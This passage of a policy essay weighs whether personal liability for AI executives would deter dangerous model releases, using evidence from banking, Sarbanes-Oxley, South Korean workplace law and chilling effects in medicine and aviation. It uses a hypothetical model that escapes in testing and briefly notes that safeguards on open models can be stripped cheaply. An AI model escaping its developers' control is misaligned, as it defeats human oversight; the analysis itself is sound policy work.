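Regulators in other industries can also ban people. In 2007 three executives of the drug company Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty, as responsible corporate officers, to a misdemeanour over the misleading marketing of the painkiller OxyContin. The government then excluded them from federal health programmes for 12 years, which made it very difficult for them to work in the industry. In 2012 a federal appeals court accepted that the government could exclude them but told it to justify the length of the ban.

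After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank cancelled or took back about $69 million of chief executive John Stumpf's pay. In 2020, he accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty over the same misconduct. US rules generally prevent banks from paying such penalties for their executives.

A ban would be harder to enforce in AI. Nobody needs a licence to work at an AI developer, so legislators would have to define which jobs were off limits, and a banned researcher could move abroad. A ban would also be much harsher for an engineer in her twenties, who could lose the only career she had trained for, than for a founder who lost his position but kept billions of dollars in shares.

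## Does personal liability deter dangerous decisions?

Supporters of individual liability expect that the prospect of prison, a ban or a large personal loss would have stopped the chief executive in the release case from ordering the release. Their argument has four premises:

1. Penalties on companies are too small, or come too late, to make a frontier AI developer careful enough about catastrophes.
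2. The people who make the decisions gain personally from taking risks.
3. Those people control the risks, so they could reduce them if they wanted to.
4. The threat of a personal sanction would change what they decide.

If all four are true, personal liability should make dangerous decisions rarer. The fourth is the hardest to establish. Researchers have tested it in other industries, with mixed results.

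### Companies cannot pay for a catastrophe

A company that cannot pay the damages it owes is "judgment-proof". *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that every AI developer is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. It cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and points out that someone might use AI to release a worse virus. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused a $16 trillion loss, the victims would recover at most about 6 cents on the dollar. The owners would lose their whole investment whether the disaster cost $1 trillion or $16 trillion, so the threat of damages gives them no additional financial reason to prevent the larger one. Regulatory penalties are far smaller than such damages. California's SB 53, for example, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation.

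Perhaps legislators should fix corporate liability instead of pursuing individuals. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Friedman would make the other frontier developers cover any damages the responsible developer could not pay, with the riskiest paying most, to give them a reason to watch each other.

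Both ideas would help, but neither would solve the whole problem. Weil acknowledges that his proposal depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a company can pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could charge developers for a $10 trillion risk one near miss at a time. If there are only ten, courts could charge them for at most $100 billion. Friedman's plan would raise more money, but even the whole industry might be unable to cover $16 trillion.

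Neither company penalties nor prison sentences could be imposed if a catastrophe left no functioning courts. For the largest risks, a personal sanction can deter only if it applies before the harm, for example to an executive who lies on a safety certificate, disobeys a regulator or is responsible for a near miss.

### What decision-makers gain

Executives can profit from a risk even if it eventually destroys their company. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated in *The Wages of Failure* that the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both investment banks collapsed in 2008. The executives lost a lot on their remaining shares, but overall they came out well ahead.

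*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that, in a sample of large US banks, those whose chief executives had more of their own wealth tied to shareholders' interests did no better in the crisis, and possibly worse. Most of these chief executives had not sold their shares before the crash and lost heavily, though they would presumably have sold if they had understood the danger. This is a problem for the deterrence argument, because a sanction cannot deter someone from taking a risk he doesn't believe exists, and at most might make him look harder for risks.

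Suppose a founder owns 2% of an AI company, and releasing a model now would add $5 billion to the company's value. He would gain $100 million from the release. A $1 million fine on the company would cost him $20,000. If the chance of the fine were 5%, its expected cost to him would be $1,000, which is trivial next to the gain.

Suppose a person who would gain $100 million from a release could be punished for it personally. The punishment deters them only if it feels worse than losing their gain divided by the chance of being punished. At a 5% chance, that is $100 million ÷ 0.05, or $2 billion. At the same chance, a salaried manager who would gain $500,000 from the release is deterred by anything that feels worse than losing $10 million.

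| Chance of punishment | Founder who gains $100 million | Manager who gains $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $50 million |
| 5% | $2 billion | $10 million |
| 20% | $500 million | $2.5 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $1 million |

These figures assume that both people care only about money, value every dollar equally, know the odds, and keep their gains even if a court punishes them. Making the founder give up his gain when caught barely changes the result. The additional sanction would still have to feel worse than losing $1.9 billion, because he keeps the $100 million 19 times out of 20.

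A more important assumption is that the founder loses the whole $100 million if he does not release the model now. In practice, he could usually delay the release. If waiting a month to find the cause of the escapes would reduce the company's value by only $200 million, he would lose $4 million, and a sanction equivalent to $80 million would be enough to deter him from releasing the model immediately. Deterring a founder from skipping a month of safety work is much easier than making him abandon a product.

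The threat of prison can deter people when fines would not, because it does not depend on what they can pay. A court cannot collect $10 million from a manager who has $1 million, and employers often indemnify their staff. But a manager might well rather lose everything she owns than spend several years in prison, so even a 5% chance of such a sentence could outweigh a $500,000 bonus.

It is less clear whether prison would deter the founder. In dollar terms he is 200 times harder to deter than the manager. But if he already has $5 billion, another $100 million will make little difference to his life, while $500,000 could pay off the manager's mortgage. He may also have a more comfortable life to lose. On the other hand, some founders care more about being first than about money, or believe their model will do enormous good, and the calculation leaves out these motives.

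The same fine, damages award or lost bonus would probably deter salaried staff much more than founders. A $10 million penalty would be a financial disaster for a salaried manager but a minor expense for a founder with $5 billion of shares. Legislators could narrow the gap by scaling the penalty to a person's stake in the company. To impose a $2 billion loss on that founder, a court would have to take 40% of the shares.

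### Does competition leave executives a choice?

The third premise seems true of the chief executive in the release case, who could have waited, but AI executives often say that competition leaves them no real choice. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the chief executive of xAI, who said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make the Terminator films come true. Musk then decided that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather take part than watch. If he is right, punishing one founder for going ahead would mostly shift the work to another without making the public safer.

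But Musk was talking about whether to build powerful AI at all. A founder who agrees with him about that could still decide to wait a month to find out why a particular model keeps escaping, though he might lose customers.

Personal liability could also reduce the competitive pressure to skip safety work. In a simple example, two developers are each deciding whether to skip a month of it. If they make the same choice, neither gains on the other. If only one skips the work, it takes $3 billion of value from its rival, so a founder who owns 2% of the company that skips gains $60 million, and a founder who owns 2% of the rival loses $60 million. Each founder is therefore $60 million better off skipping the work, whatever the other company does. Both skip it, and neither gains anything. If the law gave each founder an expected personal loss of more than $60 million for skipping, both would do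 better to complete the work. At a 5% chance of punishment, founders would have to regard the sanction as worse than losing $1.2 billion.

Personal liability can ease the pressure to race only between rivals covered by the same law. An American statute would not deter a founder in Beijing, so an American founder who thinks he is racing a Chinese company would still be under pressure to hurry. Personal liability might also change who becomes a chief executive. If cautious people turn the job down, those who accept it may be unusually confident or fond of risk, and therefore harder to deter.

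### What studies of corporate crime have found

People respond to the punishment they expect, which may differ from the punishment they are likely to receive. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* cites research in which would-be offenders largely underestimated their chances of getting caught and punished. If the founder thinks his chance of punishment is 1% when it is really 5%, only a sanction that felt worse than losing $10 billion would deter him. The cited research mostly concerns street crime, though, and NYU cautions against applying it directly to companies.

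Some of the best evidence that personal liability deters risk-taking comes from nineteenth-century bankers. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when a banker could lose his own property if his bank failed. New state laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change, so otherwise similar bankers had different amounts at stake. Banks run by men who had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest where the wife was rich.

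This supports the fourth premise because the bankers did not choose their level of liability for reasons connected with their banks, unless they chose their wedding dates with the law in mind. But they stood to lose property almost automatically if their bank failed, while an AI executive would face an uncertain prosecution. They also understood bad loans much better than anyone understands the risks of a new frontier model.

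Evidence from modern corporate crime is weaker. In the meta-analysis *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. They sorted the interventions into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspections) and combinations of these. Of the single interventions, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and not consistently, but combinations had a consistent deterrent effect on both individuals and companies.

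An earlier, longer review by the same team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), found 11 comparable results on punitive sanctions and offending by individuals. The average correlation was 0.029, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect deterrent relationship. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.14, so the data are consistent with no effect or a modest one. The average for combined interventions was 0.096, which was statistically significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in offending. Only four of the review's 25 average effects were significant, and where the team could compare designs, experiments found less deterrence than studies with weaker designs.

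These averages are difficult to interpret. The review covered offences from price-fixing to pollution, and some studies asked people what they would do in a hypothetical situation, which may differ from what they would do at work. The team later used its own data to warn that meta-analysis is problematic when definitions are so loose (Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018), in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*). Schell‐Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) point out in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* that there is also no national database of corporate crime. Researchers often have to rely on official records, in which stricter enforcement can look like a rise in crime because inspectors find more violations.

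A later review chapter, also titled *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), similarly concluded that new laws alone were ineffective, that arrests and imprisonment worked inconsistently, and that fines seemed to work only briefly and only when very high. The criminologist John Braithwaite, who has long argued for mixing persuasion with punishment, welcomed the 2016 study as "long overdue" but noted that the underlying research was too limited for most of its tests (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016).

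The results may be weak partly because the law rarely punishes individuals. *Jobs and Punishment* reports that only 27% of US prosecutors' leniency agreements with companies are accompanied by charges against any individual. If executives know this, they have little to fear, and studies of the present system may understate how much a more credible threat would deter them.

AI disasters differ from ordinary corporate crime in ways that could make punishment either a weaker or a stronger deterrent. Members of a price-fixing cartel usually know they are breaking the law, whereas an AI executive may sincerely think a release is safe. But price-fixing can go unnoticed for years, while investigators will certainly hear about a model that disables a hospital, so the executive's chance of punishment could be much higher. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't rule out a strong effect on AI executives,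 but it gives little reason to expect one from punishment alone.

### Sarbanes-Oxley certificates

Since 2002, executives who wilfully lie on a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate have faced up to 20 years in prison, so this certificate should deter if any does. However, most of the studies do not measure deterrence.

In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. If investors thought executives would be afraid to lie under oath, a company's shares should have risen when its executives signed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant reaction. Hirtle (2006) did find one among 42 bank holding companies, whose shares rose by an average of 0.3% to 0.6% more than expected. An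 oath may be worth more at banks because their accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to check, and the same could be true of AI developers. Still, the rise in share prices shows only that investors found the oath reassuring.

*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) studied behaviour more directly. Companies can inflate their reported profits through accounting choices, such as optimistic estimates of how many customers will pay, or by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Manipulation through accounting choices rose until 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through business changes, which is harder to detect and usually legal, increased after 2002.

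This suggests that executives responded partly by moving to methods the new rules didn't cover. The study can't isolate the effect of the certificates, because the Act also changed auditing and internal controls, and executives had just seen the collapse of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. An AI developer might react to a certificate about public releases by using its riskiest models only inside the company, where an escape could be just as dangerous.

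Enforcement has also been weaker than the maximum sentence suggests. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their parts in a huge accounting fraud and some testified against him. An AI executive who signed a false certificate could be just as hard to convict.

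### The Senior Managers Regime

Britain's regime for senior bankers does not require proof of what a manager knew. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority published its own evaluation of the regime, based partly on a survey of the firms it supervises. About 95% of them said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour.

This survey evidence is encouraging but weak. The firms were answering their own regulator and had spent a lot of money on compliance. The evaluation also had no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime. Managers may well have become clearer about who was responsible for what, which is valuable, but a survey can't show whether they made safer decisions. In a 2019 review by the Financial Conduct Authority, some firms had trouble explaining what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business.

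Fines on individuals have been rare. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The other notable case in the regime's first seven years was the 2023 fine on TSB's former chief information officer. The low count could mean either that the regime deters misconduct or that regulators seldom enforce it.

Bank failures are also too rare to show whether personal liability deters dangerous decisions, and this problem would be worse for AI. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and a new law halves that risk. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise from about 90% to about 95%, so such a decade would be weak evidence that the law worked. Researchers would have to measure more frequent events, such as AI systems escaping during testing, and companies might report those less often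 once individuals could be punished for them.

### Workplace deaths in South Korea

South Korea has made senior managers criminally liable for fatal accidents at work, which are common enough to count. Its *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) applies to the person with overall authority over a business, or someone with corresponding responsibility for safety. They must obey official safety orders, stop past accidents from recurring, and provide the staff, money and systems needed to prevent accidents. If a worker dies because a manager violated these duties, the manager faces at least a year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (very roughly $700,000), or both. A court can also fine the company up to 5 billion won, unless the company took due care to prevent the violation. The offence does not specify a mental element, such as intent or negligence.

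The Act took effect in January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 employees and in January 2024 for those with 5 to 49. Smaller businesses are exempt from the workplace rules. The Act also covers deaths from defective products, but it defines a product as movable property, which probably excludes an AI model that people use over the internet.

South Korea's labour ministry counts workplace deaths that it investigates as possible failures of accident prevention, while the compensation system counts those for which it approves benefits, sometimes long after the accident.

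| Year | Investigated deaths, January to September | Investigated deaths, full year | Deaths approved for compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (before the Act) | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | 828 |
| 2022 | 510 | 644 | 874 |
| 2023 | 459 | 598 | 812 |
| 2024 | 443 | 589 | 827 |
| 2025 | 457 | 605 | 872 |
| 2026 | 366 | not yet available | not yet available |

The first count fell 9% between 2022 and 2024, which looks fairly good for the Act. But the series begins in the year the Act took effect, so it cannot show the earlier trend. The second count was higher in 2025 than in 2021, although Financial News (2026) reports that officials attribute the latest rise mainly to more approvals for "labor providers", a category that includes many delivery workers.

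The death rate was already falling before the Act, which also weakens the case for it. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) reports a fall from 15.56 deaths per 100,000 insured workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021. The rate therefore fell by an average of about 6% a year before any manager could be charged under the Act, so some later improvement was likely anyway.

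The Act applied to larger workplaces first, which allows a rough comparison with smaller ones. Between 2022 and 2023, investigated deaths fell from 256 to 244 (5%) at larger workplaces and from 388 to 354 (9%) at smaller ones, which the Act did not yet cover. If the Act deterred dangerous decisions, deaths should have fallen more at the larger workplaces. In 2024, when the Act reached most smaller businesses, their deaths fell by another 4%, while deaths at larger workplaces rose by 2%. This is more consistent with deterrence, but the changes are small enough to be chance. At the ten largest construction companies, which should have felt the threat first, deaths did not fall after 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *113 Workers Die from Industrial Accidents at Top 10 Construction Companies*.

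Managers may have noticed how rarely anyone went to prison. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) reports that of the 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of 2026, one went straight to prison and 36 received suspended sentences. In the best-known case, a court sentenced the chief executive of the battery maker Aricell to 15 years after a fire killed 23 workers, but an appeal court greatly reduced the sentence. Asia Business Daily reports that judges increasingly want proof of how a top manager's own decisions or instructions led to the accident. Proving causation against an AI executive would pose a similar problem.

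Then, in the first nine months of 2026, investigated deaths fell by 20%, from 457 to 366, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026). If the deaths were independent of one another, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 29 between two such periods, so a fall of 91 is unlikely to be luck.

But the Act had been in force for four years by then, and enforcement had recently become much tougher. President Lee Jae-myung's government had declared a "war on industrial accidents", though deaths rose in 2025 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'*). For 2026 the labour ministry planned many more inspectors and more unannounced, targeted inspections (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *South Korea sharpens labour and safety enforcement in 2026*). Xinhua attributes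 the fall in deaths to stricter inspections and stronger safety efforts at workplaces. Construction accounted for 60 of the 91 fewer deaths, so less building work could also have contributed.

Inspections explain the timing better than the threat of prison does, but the two may work together, since an inspector's warning is more alarming to a manager who could be prosecuted for ignoring it. This would be consistent with Schell-Busey and colleagues' finding that combined interventions work best.

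Unlike AI executives, Korean managers also know what to fix. Fatal falls dropped by 38% in 2026, and the usual precautions against falls are guardrails and harnesses. There is no equivalent for a model that escapes for unknown reasons. But a regulator of frontier AI would have only a handful of companies to inspect, while South Korea has an enormous number of workplaces. If inspectors read the test logs before every major release, a founder's chance of punishment for hiding or ignoring an escape might be 50% instead of 5%. The sanction needed to outweigh his $100 million gain would then fall from $2 billion to $200 million.

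## Does personal liability discourage candour, safety work and research?

Inspectors can use an AI developer's test logs to catch a dangerous release only if someone ran the tests and kept the logs. Critics of individual liability argue that people will do less of both if a log could be used to send a colleague to prison. They fear a chilling effect in which people could stop writing down risks, stop reporting mistakes, refuse safety jobs, or leave the field or the state. The evidence comes mostly from medicine, aviation, cybersecurity and earthquake science. It includes one good natural experiment but no controlled trial, and much of the rest is opinion surveys and anecdotes.

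### Writing down risks

Someone who ignores a written warning can be found reckless rather than just negligent. An employee who expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to phone a colleague instead of sending an email, or to write "some open questions" instead of "3 escapes in 200 runs".

Security staff saw this danger in the case of Timothy Brown, who ran information security at SolarWinds when hackers broke into its Orion software. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Brown and the company, initially making sweeping allegations of fraud and poor controls (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025, *SolarWinds Dismissed*). The complaint drew on Brown's own internal presentations, including one that called the company's critical assets very vulnerable. According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, industry leaders feared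 that using the presentations this way would "weaponize" honest risk assessments and discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses.

A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but kept a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the rest on November 20, 2025, and cannot bring it again. It wrote in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that the decision was at its discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Brown paid no penalty but spent two years as a defendant.

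The SEC alleged that SolarWinds' public statements about its security contradicted what Brown wrote internally. A security chief can avoid such a contradiction by making the public statements honest, which is the law's purpose, but a cautious lawyer might instead suggest keeping internal notes vague.

English medicine provides better evidence. In 2015 a jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, of gross negligence manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died in her care. English doctors write reflections on their mistakes as part of their training and appraisals, and many came to believe that prosecutors had used hers against her. The organization that provided her lawyers said the court never received her reflections as evidence, but the belief persisted. In January 2018 a court removed her from the medical register, and in August another court reversed that decision.

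In a survey that year by Pulse, a British medical magazine, 52% of 682 family doctors said they had stopped writing reflections for their appraisals or changed how they wrote them. Pulse also reported a British Medical Association survey of 8,000 doctors, in which only a quarter were willing to record written reflections.

Medisauskaite, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-sectional exploration of the impact of the Dr Bawa-Garba case*, found much less change. They happened to be surveying doctors throughout the dispute, which gave them a natural experiment: 253 doctors answered before the January ruling, 149 between the two rulings and 71 after the second. Confidence that the regulator's disciplinary procedures were fair fell by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale and then partly recovered. Doctors' intention to reflect on their work or raise concerns did not measurably change.

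The two results are compatible. A doctor can intend to reflect and still write something blander than before, and Medisauskaite and colleagues did not read what anyone wrote. The magazine's survey probably attracted people who were upset about the case. Together, the two results suggest that a frightening prosecution affects what people put on paper more than their commitment to the work. Even if AI staff stayed just as committed, less candid test reports would be a serious loss for a regulator who relies on them.

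Fear can also make experts exaggerate. In March 2009, after months of small tremors around the Italian city of L'Aquila, a government commission of experts met there to discuss the risk. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. In October 2012 a court sentenced six experts and an official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, to six years in prison for manslaughter. According to LSE (2012), the accusation was about communication, because the meeting had served to reassure residents and the experts had given no advice on how to prepare. Many newspapers instead presented the sentences as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

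An appeal court cleared the six experts in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in November 2015. The higher courts found fault only with an interview De Bernardinis gave before the meeting, in which he agreed that residents could relax over a glass of wine.

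By then the trial had apparently changed how experts gave advice. In early 2013 officials evacuated hospitals and care homes in Italy's Garfagnana region over a possible earthquake that never came. The head of the country's civil protection department called such alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence", according to the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*. His spokesperson said that if a risk was between zero and 40%, scientists would now say 40%. This is an anecdote, and the officials quoted had reasons to dislike the verdict, but liability could plausibly have the same effect in AI. A head of safety who advised delaying every release would be well protected in court, but the chief executive would soon learn to ignore the advice.

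### Choosing not to know

If liability depends on knowing about a danger, the safest legal course may be not to look for it. Suppose the chief executive in the release case is a founder who would lose $4 million by delaying the release for a month. He thinks there is an even chance that testing will reveal an escape. If it does, he must delay or risk prosecution, so testing costs him an expected $2 million. If the law punishes only people who knew of a danger, he loses nothing by releasing the model untested.

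A law that also punished untested releases would reverse this. If he regarded the sanction as equivalent to losing $80 million, any chance of punishment above 2.5% would make testing cheaper. The calculation leaves out his other reasons to test. He may not want to hurt anyone, and customers will ask about safety.

A company could get most of the legal benefit of not knowing about a risk by running only a few tests. The engineer found three escapes because she ran the model 200 times. If the true rate is 1.5%, a much shorter test would probably have found none.

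| Number of runs | Chance of seeing no escape at a true rate of 1.5% | Highest rate still plausible after a clean result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74% | 14% |
| 50 | 47% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 22% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 5% | 1.5% |

After 20 runs, the chief executive could truthfully say that the company had tested the model and seen no escapes, even though the model might still escape as often as one run in seven. But the executive might not know that, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he consciously disregarded a risk that his own test had failed to find.

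The rule on wilful blindness would cover a chief executive who hears about the first escape and orders the engineer to stop at run 20, but not one who chose 20 runs at the start to save money. A negligence standard would cover the second executive if a reasonable developer would have done more runs. Under the *Park* doctrine, his ignorance would not be a defence.

### Reporting mistakes

An organization can learn from a mistake only if someone admits it, and the person who made the mistake often knows most about it. On December 26, 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, gave a 75-year-old patient a muscle-paralysing drug instead of a sedative. She had overridden a safeguard on the medication cabinet. The patient died. Vaught reported the error promptly, and the hospital fired her eight days later. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and of neglecting an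 impaired adult, and the judge gave her three years' probation.

The American Nurses Association warned that RaDonda Vaught's conviction would discourage nurses from reporting errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What’s changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught’s conviction?*. That summer, Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one hospital for *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024). All agreed that the publicity might affect reporting. Some said their managers had disciplined them, or threatened to, over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed without their reports. Eight interviews are too few to estimate how many nurses hide errors, though they help explain why a nurse might.

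Counts of reports do not show an obvious collapse. Pennsylvania hospitals, which must report safety problems to the state, filed 27.5 reports per 1,000 patient days in the first half of 2022, when the trial took place, and 30.0 in the first half of 2023. This is weak evidence against a chilling effect, because Vaught worked in another state and a higher rate might mean more errors rather than more honesty. Over 2022 as a whole, reports of less serious incidents fell while reports of serious ones rose, according to Patient Safety Learning (2023).

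American hospital staff were underreporting harm to patients long before Vaught's trial. Federal inspectors had found that staff filed no report for the vast majority of the harm done to Medicare patients, according to AHRQ PSNet, a government patient-safety site. The site suggests that one reason was confusion about what to report. A prosecution may make underreporting worse, but removing the threat of prosecution would not by itself solve it.

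The case of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, suggests that personal liability can encourage candour. In 2016 hackers stole records of about 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's data security. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the convictions in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

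Sullivan's crime was covering up the hack. If he had told the regulator about it, prosecutors would have had nothing to charge him with. A security chief who understands the case should therefore report more. But many in the profession seem to have drawn the vaguer lesson that security chiefs now go on trial when their companies are hacked. A law on AI incidents could discourage candour in the same way if people heard only that an engineer had been taken to court.

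#### How aviation protects reports

Aviation has the best-known answer to this problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their approach instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place and had told their airline, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

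Since 1976 the space agency NASA has collected confidential reports of such near misses for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes names from the reports before anyone else can use them. In return for reporting within ten days, a pilot who has broken a rule by accident usually escapes a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not apply to:

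- accidents and crimes;
- deliberate violations;
- pilots who were not competent or qualified to fly;
- pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so people will report under these terms, but it is unclear how many would have done so without them. In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment, and their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. There was no control group, but it is hard to think of another cause for so large an increase.

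Smaller increases in reporting have come from changes that had little to do with punishment. Okafor, Doshi and colleagues (2015), in *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors*, gave the emergency staff of two hospitals a simple web form, and reports rose from 81 in 2009 to 561 in 2012. This study was also uncontrolled, but the law had not changed, so inconvenient forms probably explain some of the under-reporting that people blame on fear.

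### Refusing safety posts

A sensible person might not want to be head of safety if they could go to prison for a decision the chief executive makes. Cybersecurity professionals have been discussing this problem since Sullivan's trial. In a Proofpoint survey of 1,600 chief information security officers (CISOs), 62% worried about personal liability for attacks, and a similar share would not join an employer that offered no insurance, according to CPS-VO's *CISOs Worried About Personal Liability For Breaches*. In Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026), 78% of 650 CISOs worried about liability, up from 56% a year earlier. That survey ran in July and August 2025, before the SEC dropped its case against Brown.

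The security company BlackFog surveyed 400 IT decision-makers in the United States and Britain about prosecutions of individuals. According to ITPro's *Threat of personal liability has CISOs sweating*, 70% said such cases had worsened their opinion of the chief information security officer (CISO) role, but only 15% thought the cases would deter people from becoming CISOs. In addition, 44% said their company had introduced new processes to reduce its exposure, and about four in ten said boards now took security more seriously, while one in ten had seen a bigger budget.

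All three surveys came from companies that sell security products, and none measured behaviour. They also missed anyone who had already refused the job. Taken at face value, the results show that respondents are anxious and want insurance, but mostly stay in their jobs.

The resignations after the L'Aquila verdict were just as short-lived. On October 23, 2012, the day after the court convicted the seven, a government official and four experts who advised on emergencies resigned in protest. Luciano Maiani, who led the Major Risks Commission, said professionals could no longer give impartial advice. About a week later, the commission suspended its resignation after signs of support from the government, according to PreventionWeb's *Italian scientists suspend resignation over quake ruling*.

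The evidence on doctors' careers is similar. In one American study described in *Police search and seizure during ongoing care in a pediatric emergency center*, 21.6% of third-year medical students thought malpractice risk would influence their choice of specialty. Other researchers followed 46 emergency medicine trainees over several years and found that concern about malpractice did not affect where they chose to train, but did make first-year trainees enjoy medicine less.

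These findings may not apply to a head of AI safety. There are thousands of CISOs, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and few people are qualified to run safety at any of them. If two or three of the best refused the job, the public would lose more than it would from a hundred cautious CISOs. Those who refused might also be the most troubled by the risks. A law could reduce this problem by making only people with power over the release liable. The head of safety in the release case, who could only advise, would then have little to fear.

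### Leaving the field or the state

Opponents of SB 1047 made this argument most forcefully. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Wiener that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener had already announced he was removing the perjury clause, so Kwon's warning was about the bill in general, not prison. Wiener replied that leaving California would not help, because the bill covered any company doing business there. Anthropic, which recruits from the same pool of engineers, wrote that month that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

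Others worried about start-ups and open publication. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford University, said the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs" and that its shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, since developers cannot switch off models that other people have downloaded. Brookings points out that the bill's cost threshold excluded almost all start-ups. The final amendments limited the shutdown requirement to models the developer still controlled.

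Brookings accepts that the bill might have discouraged some open releases. At the time, anyone could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might have found it careless to publish a dangerous model. Whether this counts as a chilling effect depends on whether publishing such a model is useful or reckless, which the two sides already disagreed about.

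California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters in the state, so the prediction that AI companies would leave has not come true. But SB 53 offers little evidence of what engineers would do if they faced prison, because its penalties are small and fall on companies rather than individuals. Its effect on publication would also be hard to isolate, since the leading companies were already becoming more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, almost a year before Wiener introduced SB 1047, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety.

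Some people do leave a profession out of fear. KFF Health News' *Why Nurses Are Raging and Quitting After the RaDonda Vaught Verdict* reports that Emma Moore, a nurse practitioner in Oregon, quit soon after Vaught's conviction. She had also spent two years overwhelmed by coronavirus patients, so she may already have been close to quitting. AI engineers have a stronger reason to stay because they earn far more than nurses. But they can also move more easily, since they would be welcome in London or Singapore. A criminal law that only one country enforced might therefore shift some dangerous research abroad without reducing it.

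### Four possible remedies

#### Requiring recklessness

Legislators could exclude honest mistakes by requiring proof of recklessness. The jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of negligent homicide and neglect. This requirement would have spared her the homicide conviction, but not the one for neglect. The L'Aquila experts were also tried for negligence. The requirement would not have helped Sullivan, who deliberately concealed the breach. Under it, an AI engineer who misconfigured a test environment by mistake and let a model out could tell her manager without fear of prison.

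A recklessness threshold also gives staff a reason to avoid learning about risks, because a person who never learns of a risk cannot be reckless about it. A negligence standard removes that incentive but makes engineers who have made mistakes fear liability, so no single mental element can solve both problems.

#### Mandatory testing

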